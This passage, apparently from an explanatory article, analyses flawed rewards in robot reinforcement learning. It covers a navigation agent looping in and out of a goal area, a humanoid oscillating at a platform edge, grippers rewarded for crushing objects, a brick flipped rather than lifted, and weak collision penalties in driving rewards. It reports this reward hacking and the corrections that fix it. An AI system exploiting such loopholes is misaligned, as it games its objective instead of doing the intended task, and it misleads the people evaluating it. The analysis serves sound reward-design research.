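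The table traces one such loop using that study's actions, moves of 0.25 metres and turns of 30 degrees. The photograph faces north, and the agent enters the goal area from the north, heading south.

| Part of the loop | Steps | Original reward | Corrected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drive in, facing south | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Turn to face north | 6 | +3.14 | +3.14 |
| Drive out, facing north | 1 | 0 | −3.14 |
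| Turn back to face south | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Step cost of 0.01 | 14 | −0.14 | −0.14 |
| Total | 14 | 3.00 | −0.14 |

Four rounds earn 12, more than the largest possible bonus for success. An episode could last 1,000 steps, enough for about 70 rounds and a reward of more than 200.

(*OVRL-V2* describes the angle as the one between the agent's heading and the goal's location. An agent that can only drive forwards cannot enter a circle while facing away from its centre, so the loop makes more sense with Al-Halah and colleagues' definition, which the table uses.)

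The corrected reward in the last column comes from *OVRL-V2*. It sets the angle to its maximum, π, whenever the agent is outside the goal area:

$$\hat\theta_t = \begin{cases} \theta_t & \text{if } d_t < 1 \\ \pi & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The shaping term is then the change θ̂ₜ₋₁ − θ̂ₜ at every step. An agent earns 3.14 at once if it enters the goal area already facing the right way, and if it leaves, it loses everything it earned by turning there. The term is therefore a difference in potential, and Ng and colleagues proved that shaping terms of this form leave the best policy unchanged.

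### How much the flaw cost, and whether it took scale to find

The researchers trained agents with each reward for 500 million steps. With the original reward, the agent learned the loop after about 300 million steps. Its training reward then rose sharply, while its success rate in buildings it had not seen dropped steeply. Anyone watching only the training reward would have thought the agent was improving. With the corrected reward, performance rose steadily throughout.

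The study made the comparison with two visual networks. Path efficiency here is 0 for a failure and, for a success, the length of the shortest path divided by the length of the path the agent took.

| Visual network | Reward | Success (%) | Path efficiency (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller, trained from scratch | Original | 60.6 | 27.9 |
| Smaller, trained from scratch | Corrected | 59.9 | 33.5 |
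| Larger, pretrained on images | Original | 76.5 | 44.1 |
| Larger, pretrained on images | Corrected | 82.0 | 58.7 |

With the larger network, the correction raised success by 5.5 percentage points and path efficiency by 14.6 points. Average path efficiency in successful runs, calculated by dividing path efficiency by success, rose from 58% to 72%. These figures understate the damage at the end of training because the researchers tested each agent every 25 million steps and reported the version with the highest success rate. The 76.5% therefore probably comes from before the collapse. The researchers attribute only part of the gap to reward hacking.

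They also suggest that nobody had noticed the flaw before because it appears only in large enough experiments. The results fit this idea to some extent. With the smaller network, the original reward did not reduce the success rate, although path efficiency was 5.6 points lower. Al-Halah and colleagues' agent, which used an even smaller network, succeeded in only 29.2% of tests on the same benchmark. An agent that seldom reaches the goal area has few chances to learn that it can earn more reward by leaving and coming back.

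This evidence is thin, however, because the larger agent differed from the smaller one in size, type of network and pretraining, and the comparison cannot show which of these mattered. It also doesn't show whether the smaller agent would have found the loop with more training. A bicycle simulation from 1998 produced a loop, so loops don't always require a large agent. A more likely explanation is that some loops are harder to find than others. The bicycle earned reward on any path that curved back towards the goal, whereas the navigation agent had to reach a small area and then carry out 14 actions in sequence around its edge. If that is right, a reward that has worked well for a weak agent may still contain a loop that a more capable agent will find.

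### A humanoid at the edge of a platform

More recently, in *APEX*, Wang, Leng and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated humanoid robot to climb onto platforms as high as 0.85 metres, using its arms and legs. They compared several rewards for the climb. With two of them, the robot stayed at the edge of the platform and moved back and forth, retreating abruptly and then advancing slowly.

One of these rewards gave the robot 4 points for each step on which its centre of mass was farther forward than on the previous step, and another 4 if its lower body was higher. It deducted no points for moving backward. Because the reward counted steps and ignored distance, it favoured an uneven rhythm of moving forward slowly over many steps and back quickly in a few. A robot that edges forward for nine steps and jumps back to its starting position on the tenth earns 36 points for forward movement despite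 making no overall progress.

The other reward depended on the direction of the robot's velocity. Each step earned 8 if the robot moved straight towards the goal and −8 if it moved straight away, however far it moved. A robot that took nine slow steps forward and one fast step back to where it started would therefore earn 72 − 8 = 64. The robot also lost reward for moving too slowly, which would have limited how much it could gain this way. To rule out loops, the penalty for retreat has to match the ground lost.

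Wang and colleagues describe the back-and-forth motion as a local optimum, meaning that small changes to the robot's behaviour could not improve it. Under the first of the two rewards, the motion may even have earned more than climbing. That reward stopped as soon as the robot completed the climb, so a robot that climbed quickly gave up whatever it could have earned at the edge for the rest of the episode. Scoring a successful climb with the same reward would show which behaviour earned more.

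Wang and colleagues call their solution a *ratchet progress reward*. The training program records the robot's best progress so far in the episode. On each step, the robot receives 0 if it beats the record and −1 if it does not, so moving back and forth over old ground earns −1 every time. With this reward, the robot completed 98.8% of 1,000 simulated climbs, and a physical robot completed 44 of 45 climbs onto platforms of 0.6 to 0.8 metres. Wang and colleagues did not try the alternative rewards on the physical robot.

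The ratchet does not depend on the size of each improvement, so the robot has no reason to rush. Wang and colleagues wanted this because a reward based on distance to the goal had produced violent jumps when they relaxed the penalties for hard contact. During a real climb, the robot briefly paused its torso at the edge while placing its leading leg on the platform. In principle, a robot could also avoid the penalty by creeping forward slightly at every step without ever finishing, but the high success rate shows that this did not happen.

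When a robot is rewarded only for new records, the same position can earn different rewards depending on how far the robot has already been, and its current state does not contain that information. Wang and colleagues therefore added the record as an input to the network that estimates future reward during training. A coarser version of the record-based reward appears in *Adaptive Policy Switching of Two-Wheeled Differential Robots for Traversing over Diverse Terrains* (2026), where a wheeled robot earns a reward for crossing each of a series of circles around its target, but only once per circle.

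When progress is harder to measure than distance, a reward can subtract for lost progress only if the loss is detected. *Event2Reward* (2026) trains a neural network to estimate how much of a manipulation task a robot has completed, and rewards changes in that estimate. According to the paper, the estimate must fall when the robot undoes something it had achieved, or the robot may earn a positive reward for the mistake.

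### When a one-sided reward does no harm

Some researchers still use one-sided progress rewards, and they have a reasonable argument for doing so. In the earlier example, a robot stuck behind a wall had to give up reward to back away and find the door. A one-sided reward doesn't penalize the retreat, so it removes this obstacle to learning. But it also encourages the robot to drive into the dead end first. The robot earns 6 for driving to the wall, nothing for backing away, 5 for the distance from the door to the dock and 2.5 for docking, or 13.5 in total, compared with 10.5 for going directly to the door and then to the dock.

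Hao (2026), in *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation*, uses a one-sided term that rewards a simulated robot arm for progress towards a target behind two pillars but adds no extra penalty when the arm has to move away from the target to get round them. The arm earns 1 for each metre of progress but moves at most 0.05 metres per step, so a move forward and back earns no more than 0.05. Those two steps carry a penalty of 0.10, and the arm also loses reward at every step in proportion to its distance from the target, so looping always results in a net loss.

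Hao also trained the arm without the progress term, with 30 training runs for each version. With pillars of the size used in training, the arm reached the target without a collision in 94.3% of attempts with the term and 93.7% without it. With the largest pillars, the figures were 89.4% and 88.3%. The one-sided term did no damage here, but it contributed very little because the penalty for distance already favored moving toward the target.

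## Rewards for force and contact, and the gripper that crushes the object

A robot hand reaching for a cup has no effect on it until the fingers touch it, whereas a robot driving towards a dock makes progress with every metre. An untrained hand may rarely touch the cup in a useful way, so designers often reward contact or grip force. The grip must be firm enough to stop the object slipping but not so firm that it breaks. If the reward keeps rising with force, the robot may earn the most by crushing the object.

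### Why designers reward contact

In *ContactExplorer*, Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated arm and hand on seven tasks. In the hardest, the hand had to retrieve an object from a walled space. With only the task's own reward, it never succeeded in five training runs. Starting each attempt with the hand already near the object raised the average success rate to 33%. A reward for contact raised it to 88% without this special start.

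The contact reward has two parts. One rewards a finger for touching a region of the object that it has seldom touched, and the other draws the fingers towards such regions. With either part alone, success on the retrieval task averaged only 36%. Liu and colleagues also tested a reward for unfamiliar distances between hand and object. Over the seven tasks, success averaged 54% with this reward, 58% with the task reward alone and 86% with the full contact reward. They explain that the distance reward encourages the hand to approach the object without requiring contact.

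A hand can sometimes succeed without a contact reward. On the other six tasks, hands trained with the task reward alone reached between 36% and 92%. A contact reward helps most where useful contact is hard to find by chance.

This reward does little to encourage squeezing. A touch counts once its force exceeds 0.01 newtons (N), and pressing harder does not increase the reward. The reward for a touch also shrinks with repetition, to half its original size by the fourth time. However, a touch of 0.01 N is weak evidence that a grip will hold, so some designers reward force directly.

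### The gripper calculation

Suppose a gripper with two fingers has to lift a cup with a mass of 0.3 kg. Friction has to support the cup's weight, and with a friction coefficient of 0.4, each finger supports 0.4 N for every newton with which it presses. The force needed per finger is

$$F \geq \frac{0.3 \times 9.81}{2 \times 0.4} \approx 3.7 \text{ N}.$$

If the cup breaks at 15 N, the useful range is from 3.7 to 15 N. A grip of 5 N is sensible because it leaves enough spare friction to accelerate the cup upwards at about 3.5 m/s².

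Suppose an attempt lasts 100 steps. The designer gives a reward of 0.05 per step for each newton of force per finger, and 10 for a successful lift. The last column shows what happens if force above 5 N earns nothing extra.

| Behaviour | Force reward | Lift bonus | Total | Total with a 5 N cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grip at 5 N and lift | 25 | 10 | 35 | 35 |
| Grip at 14 N and lift | 70 | 10 | 80 | 35 |
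| Squeeze at 40 N and crush the cup | 200 | 0 | 200 | 25 |

Without the cap, crushing the cup earns almost six times as much as lifting it gently. The cup breaks at 15 N, so a successful lift can earn at most 85, and any gripper that can squeeze harder than 17 N earns more by crushing. The bonus would have to exceed 175 for the gentle lift to beat the 40 N squeeze. Even then, the best policy would be to grip just below the breaking point, because each extra newton adds 5 to the total.

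The cap reverses the order. It doesn't have to be exact, since any cap below 17 N makes some successful lift the best policy. But a cap of 14 N would still encourage a grip that is 1 N short of breaking the cup. A cap that is too low is a smaller problem. With a 3 N cap, holding the cup too loosely to lift it earns 15, and gripping it hard enough to lift it earns 25.

Ending the attempt when the cup breaks would also work. The 40 N squeeze would then earn its reward of 2 for only one step. But the training program has to detect the break, which is difficult on a real robot and impossible in a simulator where cups don't break.

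### What recent force rewards leave unpunished

Recent papers use force rewards of several shapes. Most avoid paying for unlimited force, but few give the robot a reason to avoid it.

Huang, Huai and colleagues (2026), in *HiFun*, clip the reward at a maximum. They train real robot hands to use tools such as a power drill and a pipette. A person first guides the hand through the motion, and the researchers record the forces at the fingertips and set a maximum for each finger. The force reward is

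$$\sum_i \min\left(\lVert f_i \rVert,\; F_{\max}^{(i)}\right),$$

where *fᵢ* is the force at fingertip *i*. Force above the maximum earns nothing more, but it costs nothing either. The formula also ignores the direction of the force, so a finger that presses the wrong way can earn as much as one that presses correctly. Other parts of the method limit this: the hand loses reward for departing from the demonstrated pose, and a human operator decides whether each attempt succeeded. The trained robots succeeded in 98.3% of trials over six tasks. These tasks mostly involved sturdy tools, so the result says little about fragile objects.

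Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *HAIC*, penalise only a shortage of force. Their humanoid robot carries boxes, pushes carts and rides a skateboard. Its force term is

$$\exp\left(-\frac{\max(0,\; F_{\text{thr}} - \lVert F \rVert)}{\sigma}\right),$$

where *F*₍thr₎ is the required force and σ sets how quickly the reward falls below it. The term equals 1 at the threshold and stays there however hard the robot presses. It multiplies a term for position, so the hand also has to be in the right place.

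*DeVI* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) trains simulated human figures to imitate generated videos of people handling objects. When the video shows contact, the reward includes the share of the hand's force sensors that read above a threshold of 0.1, so a reading just above the threshold counts as much as one a hundred times higher. *ETac* (2026) similarly rewards the share of a hand's links that touch the object, to prevent slipping.

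Kim and colleagues add a penalty on power, which they say prevents excessive forces. But mechanical power at a joint is torque multiplied by speed, so the penalty doesn't discourage a steady crushing grip, in which the joints don't move.

In *Closing the Reality Gap* (2025), from ByteDance's Seed laboratory, a user specifies how hard a five-fingered hand should grip. Each of the four fingers receives, while it touches the object,

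$$\exp\left(-\frac{(F_i - F_{\text{target}})^2}{2\sigma^2}\right),$$

provided that the force is within set limits. This reward falls on both sides of the target, so squeezing too hard costs a finger its reward. The thumb earns the full amount anywhere within its limits. In a simple pinch that gap matters less than it seems, because the thumb's force has to balance that of the fingers. The palm can also support an object, however, and then the thumb can press harder.

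More seriously, the target force is a fraction of the maximum force, and the reward doesn't account for how much the object can withstand. If the user asks for 40 N on the cup, the robot gets the highest reward by crushing it. The designer no longer has to guess one force that suits every object, but someone still has to choose the right force for each one.

Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Dexterous Manipulation Using Contact Wrench Guidance From Human Demonstration*, set upper and lower bounds on a different quantity, which is how strongly the robot's contacts could act on the object. A *wrench* is a force and a torque acting together on an object. For many directions of pushing and twisting, they calculate this strength for both the human's contacts and the robot's, and compare the two. With a tolerance of 20%, if the human scored 0.5 in one direction, the robot would keep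 the full reward for that direction as long as it scored between 0.4 and 0.6.

The calculation gives every set of contacts the same total force of one unit, so the upper bound doesn't protect against squeezing. Zhu and colleagues fixed the total because their demonstrations don't show how hard people press, and because force levels transfer poorly between different hands and from simulation to reality. The reward therefore limits where and in which direction the robot touches the object, but two grips at the same points get the same reward whether they apply 5 N or 40 N.

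The next table applies these rules to one finger that is in the right place, on hardware that allows 40 N. The cap, threshold or target is 5 N, σ is 2 N, and each reward is scaled to 1 at 5 N.

| Rule | 3 N | 5 N | 40 N | What it leaves unpunished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional to force, no cap | 0.60 | 1 | 8 | Excess force, which it rewards |
| Clipped, as in Huang and colleagues | 0.60 | 1 | 1 | Force above the cap |
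| Shortage only, as in Li and colleagues | 0.37 | 1 | 1 | Force above the threshold |
| Contact or no contact, as in Kim and colleagues | 1 | 1 | 1 | A hard squeeze without movement |
| Commanded force, fingers, as in *Closing the Reality Gap* | 0.61 | 1 | 0 | A command too high for the object |
| Commanded force, thumb, same paper | 1 | 1 | 1 | Any force within the limits |
| Contact wrench, as in Zhu and colleagues | 1 | 1 | 1 | Any force at suitable points and directions |

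Only the commanded-force rule for the fingers gives a 40 N squeeze a lower reward than a 5 N grip. But that reward is almost flat far from the target force, so reducing the squeeze from 40 to 30 N raises it by practically nothing. A policy that already squeezes much too hard therefore gets little training signal to loosen its grip.

### Testing the commanded-force reward

*Closing the Reality Gap* combines the force reward with a similar one for the torque at each finger's joints. The researchers trained the hand with both rewards and with each alone, and compared the resulting ranges of contact force and joint torque. The table gives these ranges on the paper's scales.

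| Rewards used | Contact force | Joint torque |
|---|---|---|
| Force and torque | 44.5–93.9 | 1.09–1.52 |
| Force only | 37.3–70.0 | 0.69–0.75 |
| Torque only | 38.5–47.1 | 0.85–1.02 |

With the torque reward alone, the range of contact force was narrow. Joint torque was supposed to indicate a firm grip, but the paper suggests that the hand learned to tense its joints without passing the force to its fingertips. With the force reward alone, contact force varied more, but joint torques stayed low, which the paper says could lead to weak grasps that slip.

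Using both rewards together gave the widest range of force and made the force follow the user's commands most closely. The paper concludes that robust grasping requires both. The ablation supports the claim that the combination improves control over force, but it did not measure how often objects were dropped or damaged. The combination also raised the lowest contact force by about 19%, from 37.3 to 44.5. That may help with a sturdy object, but with a fragile one the lowest force the hand can apply may matter more than the width of the range.

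### The brick that the robot turned over

A well-known earlier case shows the same problem with a reward for height instead of force. In *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, Popov and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated arm to pick up a Lego brick and stack it on another. One version of the reward measured the height of the brick's bottom face. As long as the brick stays upright, that face can rise only if the brick does. The arm instead learned to raise the face by turning the brick over.

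Turning over a brick 4 cm tall earns the same reward as lifting it 4 cm. If the reward kept rising with height, lifting the brick higher would earn more, but that requires a secure grasp, while a well-placed push may be enough to tip the brick. An algorithm that learns by trial and error could easily find the push first. If any height above 3 cm counted as a successful lift, turning the brick over would earn the full reward.

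Measuring the height of the brick's centre would remove the reward for turning it upside down, but the robot could still raise the centre of a long brick by standing it on its end. The height of the brick's lowest point is a better measure, because it stays at zero while any part of the brick rests on the table. A robot could still toss the brick into the air, so the program should also check that the brick stays up.

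The program measured the height of the face correctly, but that height did not show whether the robot had lifted the brick. The robot did not mislead any person or camera, unlike the simulated claw that Dharna and colleagues describe, which only appeared to grasp an object.

### Simulators in which nothing breaks

Most robots that learn by reinforcement practise in simulation first. According to *Closing the Reality Gap*, the simulators mainly treat objects as rigid bodies. They leave out much of how real materials deform, so a simulated cup can survive a grip that would crush a real one.

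With the uncapped reward, a robot that squeezes the unbreakable cup at 40 N can still lift it, and earns 200 + 10 = 210. The task measure also records a success, so no test in that simulator will reveal that the robot will break the real cup the first time it picks it up. Tests in simulation also missed the problem with the robots that slid along walls.

The cap helps less here than it did before. Force above 5 N adds no reward, so lifting the unbreakable cup earns 35 at either 5 N or 40 N, and the reward does not favour the gentler grip. Other parts of training may then favour the harder one. For example, researchers often vary friction and mass in simulation so that a policy will work on many objects. If friction sometimes falls to 0.2, the cup needs 7.4 N, and a robot that cannot tell how slippery the cup is does better to grip firmly every time. As long as excess force carries no penalty,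 the robot has no reason to stop at 8 N, which is enough to hold the cup.

A simulator may record no damage even when a simulated hand visibly sinks into an object. Kim and colleagues explain that rigid-body simulators only approximate contacts, so fingers and objects overlap slightly. In their 15 test cases, the overlap averaged 2.4 mm and reached 7.1 mm with a camera. Some of this overlap may be only visual, because simulators often use simpler shapes for collisions than for display.

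Errors in the simulated physics can also make a weak grip look adequate. *Closing the Reality Gap* reports that policies often exploit unrealistic friction and learn precarious two-finger pinches that fail on a real robot. The researchers addressed this by turning the simulated hand palm up and dropping objects into it, which encouraged it to close its fingers around them. This makes a secure grasp easier to learn, but it doesn't teach the hand when an object would break.

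*OopsieVerse* (2026) adds damage to the simulation by giving the robot and each object a health score, which falls with harmful impacts, compression, stretching, heat or water. It calculates damage from quantities that simulators already provide, such as forces and motion. The score can be part of the reward or used only for testing. In either case, it would show that the 40 N grip damages the cup, provided that the cup's damage threshold is realistic.

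*Sim-to-Real Gentle Manipulation of Deformable and Fragile Objects with Stress-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2025) simulates soft objects and penalises the robot for the stress inside them. The robot learned from camera images, with the help of demonstrations and training that gradually got harder. It then picked up and pushed real fragile objects with little damage and no further training. Differences between simulated and real soft objects remain a problem, according to the paper.

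Simulating breakage is at an earlier stage. In *SceneAgent* (2026), simulated hands tear a sheet of parchment from a roll, and ceramic jars shatter on impact. The parchment's strength is an engineering estimate that the researchers have not yet checked against measured breaking forces. All the demonstrations use scripted movements, so they don't show whether a robot could learn gentler behaviour from such a simulation.

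A penalty for damage can also make learning harder. *Learning Gentle Object Manipulation with Curiosity-Driven Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) trained agents to press an ordinary block and a fragile one with more than 5 N of force. With the task reward alone, agents learned to press the ordinary block quickly but hit it hard. Of the four reward combinations tested, only one worked well for both blocks. It combined the task reward, a penalty for impacts and a curiosity reward for impact penalties that the agent could not yet predict. Without the curiosity reward, the penalty probably discourages an untrained agent from touching the block before it has learned to do so gently.

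### Crushing without a reward

A robot can crush an object for reasons other than a wrong reward. The robots in *Just Add Force for Contact-Rich Robot Policies* crushed objects after learning only from 130 demonstrations of successful grasps. The researchers compared policies that received force readings with policies that received only the gripper's position, the camera images and the instruction. Each type made ten attempts on each of ten delicate objects, including raspberries, eggs and potato chips. The policies with force readings succeeded in 82% of attempts and the others in 54%.

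Policies without force readings deformed the object in about 94% of their failures and let it slip in the rest. For policies with force readings, the share of failures with a deformed object was 72%. The policies without force readings often kept closing the gripper after contact. All the demonstrations were successful grasps, so the robot did not learn to crush objects from them. The results suggest that a policy needs to sense force to reproduce a gentle grip reliably.

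A robot with a well-designed reward could also crush the object. As with the docking robot, scoring a hand-guided run with the training reward helps show whether the reward is at fault. In the cup example, the reward is at fault because it gives the gentle lift 35 and the crushing squeeze 200. If the gentle lift scored higher, the force sensors or the controller would be worth checking too.

This test still depends on deciding what counts as damage. In the imitation experiment, tomatoes and peppers survived each grasp by the policies that had no force readings, but were noticeably mushy after ten grasps. The researchers counted these grasps as successes because how much softening is acceptable depends on who will use the produce. The same robot could therefore score differently depending on whether the tomato is checked after each grasp or after ten.

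## Sums of many reward terms and their weights

In the gripper example, the balance between a reward for force and a bonus for lifting decided whether the robot crushed the cup. Rewards for real robots often have many more terms, covering task progress, energy use, smoothness, posture and collisions. The designer multiplies each term by a weight and adds the results:

$$r = w_1 r_1 + w_2 r_2 + \dots + w_n r_n.$$

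The weights set exchange rates between the terms, such as how much extra energy the robot should use to arrive a second earlier. Designers seldom calculate these rates.

*Towards Embodiment Scaling Laws in Robot Locomotion* (2025) trains simulated robots to walk with a reward of at least 18 terms, whose weights range from 0.000005 to 120. Readers can't tell from the weights alone which terms matter most, because the terms have different units. The penalty for walking at the wrong height is 30 times the squared error, so if heights are in metres, walking 10 cm too low reduces the reward by 0.3 per step. The penalty for joint torque is 0.00024 times the squared torque, so reducing the torque on one joint from 40 to 19 newton-metres raises the reward by about 0.3. A robot that could do this by crouching 10 cm would therefore get about the same reward as before. This may or may not be desirable,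 but it is hard to see from the two weights.

### The price of a collision

Suppose a robot gets 10 for passing through a door and loses 100 for a collision, and it passes safely nine times out of ten. Trying to pass is worth

$$0.9 \times 10 - 0.1 \times 100 = -1,$$

and stopping in front of the door is worth 0, so the best policy is to stop. The two options are equal at a penalty of 90. In general, with a bonus *B*, a penalty *C* and a probability *p* of passing safely, the robot should try if

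$$p\,B > (1-p)\,C.$$

With these weights, *p* has to be above about 91%.

Whether stopping is a mismatch depends on how bad a collision would be. If the robot would knock someone down on one trip in ten, it should stay where it is, and the reward has produced the right behavior. If it would only brush the door frame with a soft bumper, the designer would probably accept one bump for nine successful trips, and the penalty is too high. The designer can check the penalty by deciding how many successful trips would make up for one collision and comparing that number with the ten implied by the weights here.

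A robot may also stop because it hasn't yet learned to pass safely. If practice could raise its success rate to 95%, an attempt to pass would have an expected reward of 4.5. Earlier in training, when it passes safely only half the time, the expected reward is −45, and the penalty would have to be below 10 for an attempt to be better than stopping. If the robot learns to stop at this stage, it gets no more practice, so a penalty that suits a trained robot can prevent it from learning to pass.

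The other terms also affect which option is better. If the penalty is 0.01 per step and the robot waits for 500 steps, stopping is worth −5. Passing is then the better option again, so a small time penalty has made a 10% risk of collision acceptable.

### Crash rates that published driving rewards would accept

In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021), Knox, Allievi and colleagues applied this kind of calculation to published research. They reviewed 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving and studied 10 in detail, often writing to the papers' authors for missing information. For nine of the ten, they could estimate the total reward for three trips: one in which the car crashes halfway, one in which it stays parked, and one in which it arrives safely.

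Seven of the nine rewards gave the crash a higher score than staying parked. The table shows one of the seven, from the paper that introduced the driving simulator CARLA, and the two exceptions.

| Task | Crash halfway | Stay parked | Arrive safely | Success rate at which driving breaks even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA, 1 km drive | 501 | 0 | 1,003 | None needed |
| Crossing an intersection | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 | 83.5% |
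| Driving through a crowd | −2,342 | −120 | −31 | 96.2% |

(For the crowd task, Knox and colleagues print −516 for the crash, which omits the part of the penalty that depends on speed. Their success rate matches the full penalty, which the table uses.)

The CARLA reward adds 1 for each metre of progress and deducts 0.00002 for total collision damage, so wrecking the car reduces the reward by as much as losing a fiftieth of a millimetre of progress. It deducts another 2 for leaving the lane. A car that crashes after 500 metres therefore keeps almost all of its accumulated reward.

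Knox and colleagues converted the break-even rates into distances. At 83.5%, the car completes about five 20-metre trips for each crash, or one collision every 0.11 km. The strictest of the nine rewards, the one for driving through a crowd, breaks even at about one collision per kilometre. That is about 2,000 times the crash rate of drunk 16- and 17-year-olds in the United States, which Knox and colleagues estimated by multiplying the rate of police-reported crashes for that age group by 37.

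The comparison is rough because Knox and colleagues had to assume some speeds and distances, and because one of the nine tasks was a racing game, which they say should not be held to real-world standards. The two strictest rewards also came from tasks that involve only difficult driving. But even if such situations made up only 1% of an ordinary journey and the rest were free of risk, one collision per km would become one per 100 km, which is still 20 times the drunk teenagers' rate.

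These figures do not predict how often the trained cars would crash. All nine rewards score a safe arrival above a crash, so a car that can avoid collisions without giving up other reward should do so. The low penalties matter when safety requires a trade-off, such as driving more slowly or sometimes not driving at all.

One argument for low collision penalties is that high ones teach the car not to move. Knox and colleagues reply that designers can start with a better policy, or raise the collision weight during training until it reaches its true value. They also suggest measuring every term in money, so that the terms need no separate weights. The US Department of Transportation, for example, valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020. A common unit can also help with smaller trade-offs. *Learning Energy-Efficient Air--Ground Actuation for Hybrid Robots on Stair-Like Terrain* (2026)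 trains a robot with both wheels and propellers, and bases its energy penalty on the estimated electrical energy each uses. A penalty on command size would have been the same for equally large commands to the wheels and the propellers, however much energy each used.

### Tuning by trial and error

Most designers adjust the weights until the robot behaves well. Knox and colleagues heard from researchers behind eight driving papers, all of whom had designed their rewards by trial and error. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 24 experts and found that 92% had designed their most recent reward this way.

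Booth and colleagues tested the consequences in a small grid world with food in one corner and water in another. The agent can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and at each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. The task measure is the number of steps, out of 200, when the agent isn't hungry. The reward consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

They trained agents with 5,196 versions of this reward and ranked the versions by the task measure, summed over all of training. Then they changed one setting of the learning algorithm, the discount factor, from 0.99 to 0.8 and ranked the versions again. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.07, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. One version gave about 94,000 steps without hunger at 0.8 and about 13,000 at 0.99. In a smaller test with 107 rewards and four learning algorithms,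 the correlations ranged from −0.08 to 0.25.

Some of this is expected, since the discount factor changes which policy is best. Adding up results over all of training also penalises rewards that lead to slow learning, even if the final policy is good. Still, the results suggest that weights tuned for one algorithm may not suit another. Comparisons between algorithms may also be less fair, because the reward may favour the one the designer used to tune it.

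Booth and colleagues then gave 30 people with training in reinforcement learning, most of them students, an hour to design a reward for this task. In 53% of cases, the final reward favoured the wrong behaviour in at least one layout of the grid. One participant reasoned that being neither hungry nor thirsty was best, being hungry and thirsty was worst, and thirst was worse than hunger. The resulting rewards were:

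| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −1 | 0.3 |
| Not hungry | −0.35 | 1 |

Each number looks reasonable, but the best policy is to stay at the water and drink forever, which earns 0.3 per step. In the hardest layout, the food is nine steps away, and the agent has only a 39% chance of reaching it before becoming thirsty again. If it does, it earns about 2.7 on the way and 10 while eating, then loses about 9 walking back thirsty. The round trip therefore earns 3.7 over about 28 steps, while staying at the water earns 8.4. Most participants (83%) judged how good each state was, and only 30% mentioned how rewards add up over time.

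The study also looked for overfitting among 22 participants who had tried several rewards and whose final choice worked in at least the easy layouts. For 15 of them, a reward they had abandoned did clearly better than their final choice with at least one of three standard algorithms. This shows that their final choices did not carry over well across algorithms, but it doesn't show that those choices were the best for the algorithms the participants had used. The required margin was small, at 2% of the highest possible score. All the experiments used one simple task, so they can't show how common these errors are in robotics.

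### Learning the task before the penalties

Freitag, Ceder and colleagues (2024), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning for Complex Reward Functions*, deal with penalties that get in the way of learning by adding them later. They split the reward into task terms and constraint terms,

$$r = r_b + w_c\, r_c,$$

and train first on *r_b* alone. When the estimated future reward of the policy's actions has stayed above a threshold for a while, the program switches to the full reward. It also recalculates the rewards for earlier experience, so that the robot can continue to learn from it.

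In one test, a simulated finger had to spin an object, with a penalty for large actions. An algorithm trained on the full reward from the start hardly learned the task and mainly reduced the penalty. It scored −118 on average, compared with 630 for the same algorithm with the two-stage method. Both scores use the full reward, so the successful policy did earn more under that reward, but training on it from the start failed to find that policy.

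The mobile-robot experiment had more competing terms. A simulated robot had to reach a goal within 300 steps, on maps with walls and moving obstacles. It received a reward of 100 for reaching the goal, plus a small reward for progress along a planned path. The constraint terms rewarded it for keeping to a set speed, accelerating gently and staying near the path. The reward did not include a collision penalty, because in earlier tests such a penalty had mostly hindered exploration without improving the final policy.

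Each constraint term ranged from −1 to 1. Freitag and colleagues chose this range over 0 to 1 to discourage the robot from crashing immediately, but it seems more likely to have the opposite effect. A crash ends the episode, so a robot that is losing reward at every step can get a higher total by crashing. With rewards between 0 and 1, ending the episode early would never raise the total.

The experiments covered eight values of *w_c* from 0 to 1, with two learning algorithms and four training runs for each setting. The two-stage versions reached the goal more often than the standard versions, and their advantage grew as the weight on the constraints increased. One two-stage version kept a high success rate at every weight.

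The follow-up paper *Decoupling Task and Behavior* (Freitag, Åkesson and Chehreghani, 2026) reports that the two-stage method raised the average success rate from 52.4% to 65.8% in the mobile-robot task and from 62.1% to 97.6% in four simulated manipulation tasks. In the manipulation tasks, the behaviour terms had a weight of 0.25 and the task terms 0.75. Even this modest behaviour weight had substantially reduced the success of the standard algorithms.

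In some environments, however, the two-stage method earned less total reward than standard training. According to the follow-up, this happened mostly where agents scored well on the behaviour terms without learning the task. In those environments, failing at the task may earn more total reward than completing it, and a two-stage method cannot fix that because it ends by training on the same reward. The 2024 paper also reports that policies sometimes got worse after the switch. Lee warns that changing the weights during training can leave a policy suited to an intermediate objective, and recommends tracking success and each reward term separately.

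Other methods adjust the weights continuously. In *Reward Training Wheels* (2025), a second learning system changes the auxiliary terms as the robot improves. Leaving the penalties out can also fail. In *Gain Tuning Is Not What You Need* (2025), a simulated four-legged robot was trained only to move forward. It tilted by more than 30 degrees, and its estimated probability of violating the limits was 0.85.

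### Patching a reward term by term

Teams often discover which reward terms they need by watching the robot fail. *HomeRobot Open Vocabulary Mobile Manipulation Challenge 2023 Participant Report* (Kuzma, Humennyy and Partsey, 2024) describes this process for a household robot that had to find an object, pick it up and put it on a particular piece of furniture.

Placing the object was the weakest step, so they examined 32 attempts that had failed there. In 25%, the object did not stay in place, and in 22% the robot missed the furniture. In 16%, the arm got in the way of the camera. They added terms to address some of these problems:

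| Event | Original reward | Final reward |
|---|---|---|
| Object touches the right surface | 5 | 70 |
| Each step it stays there | 1 | 25 |
| Getting closer to the furniture | None | Up to 40 in total |
| Keeping the furniture in view | None | Up to 30 in total |
| Each step with the camera blocked | None | −5 |
| Each step too far from the start | None | −5 |

Because the third and fourth terms are limited, the robot can earn at most 70 by standing near the furniture and looking at it. That equals the reward for the first contact, but placing the object adds at least another 95 if the object stays there for one step. Kuzma and colleagues had also planned a penalty for waiting in the final position, but their final values don't include it.

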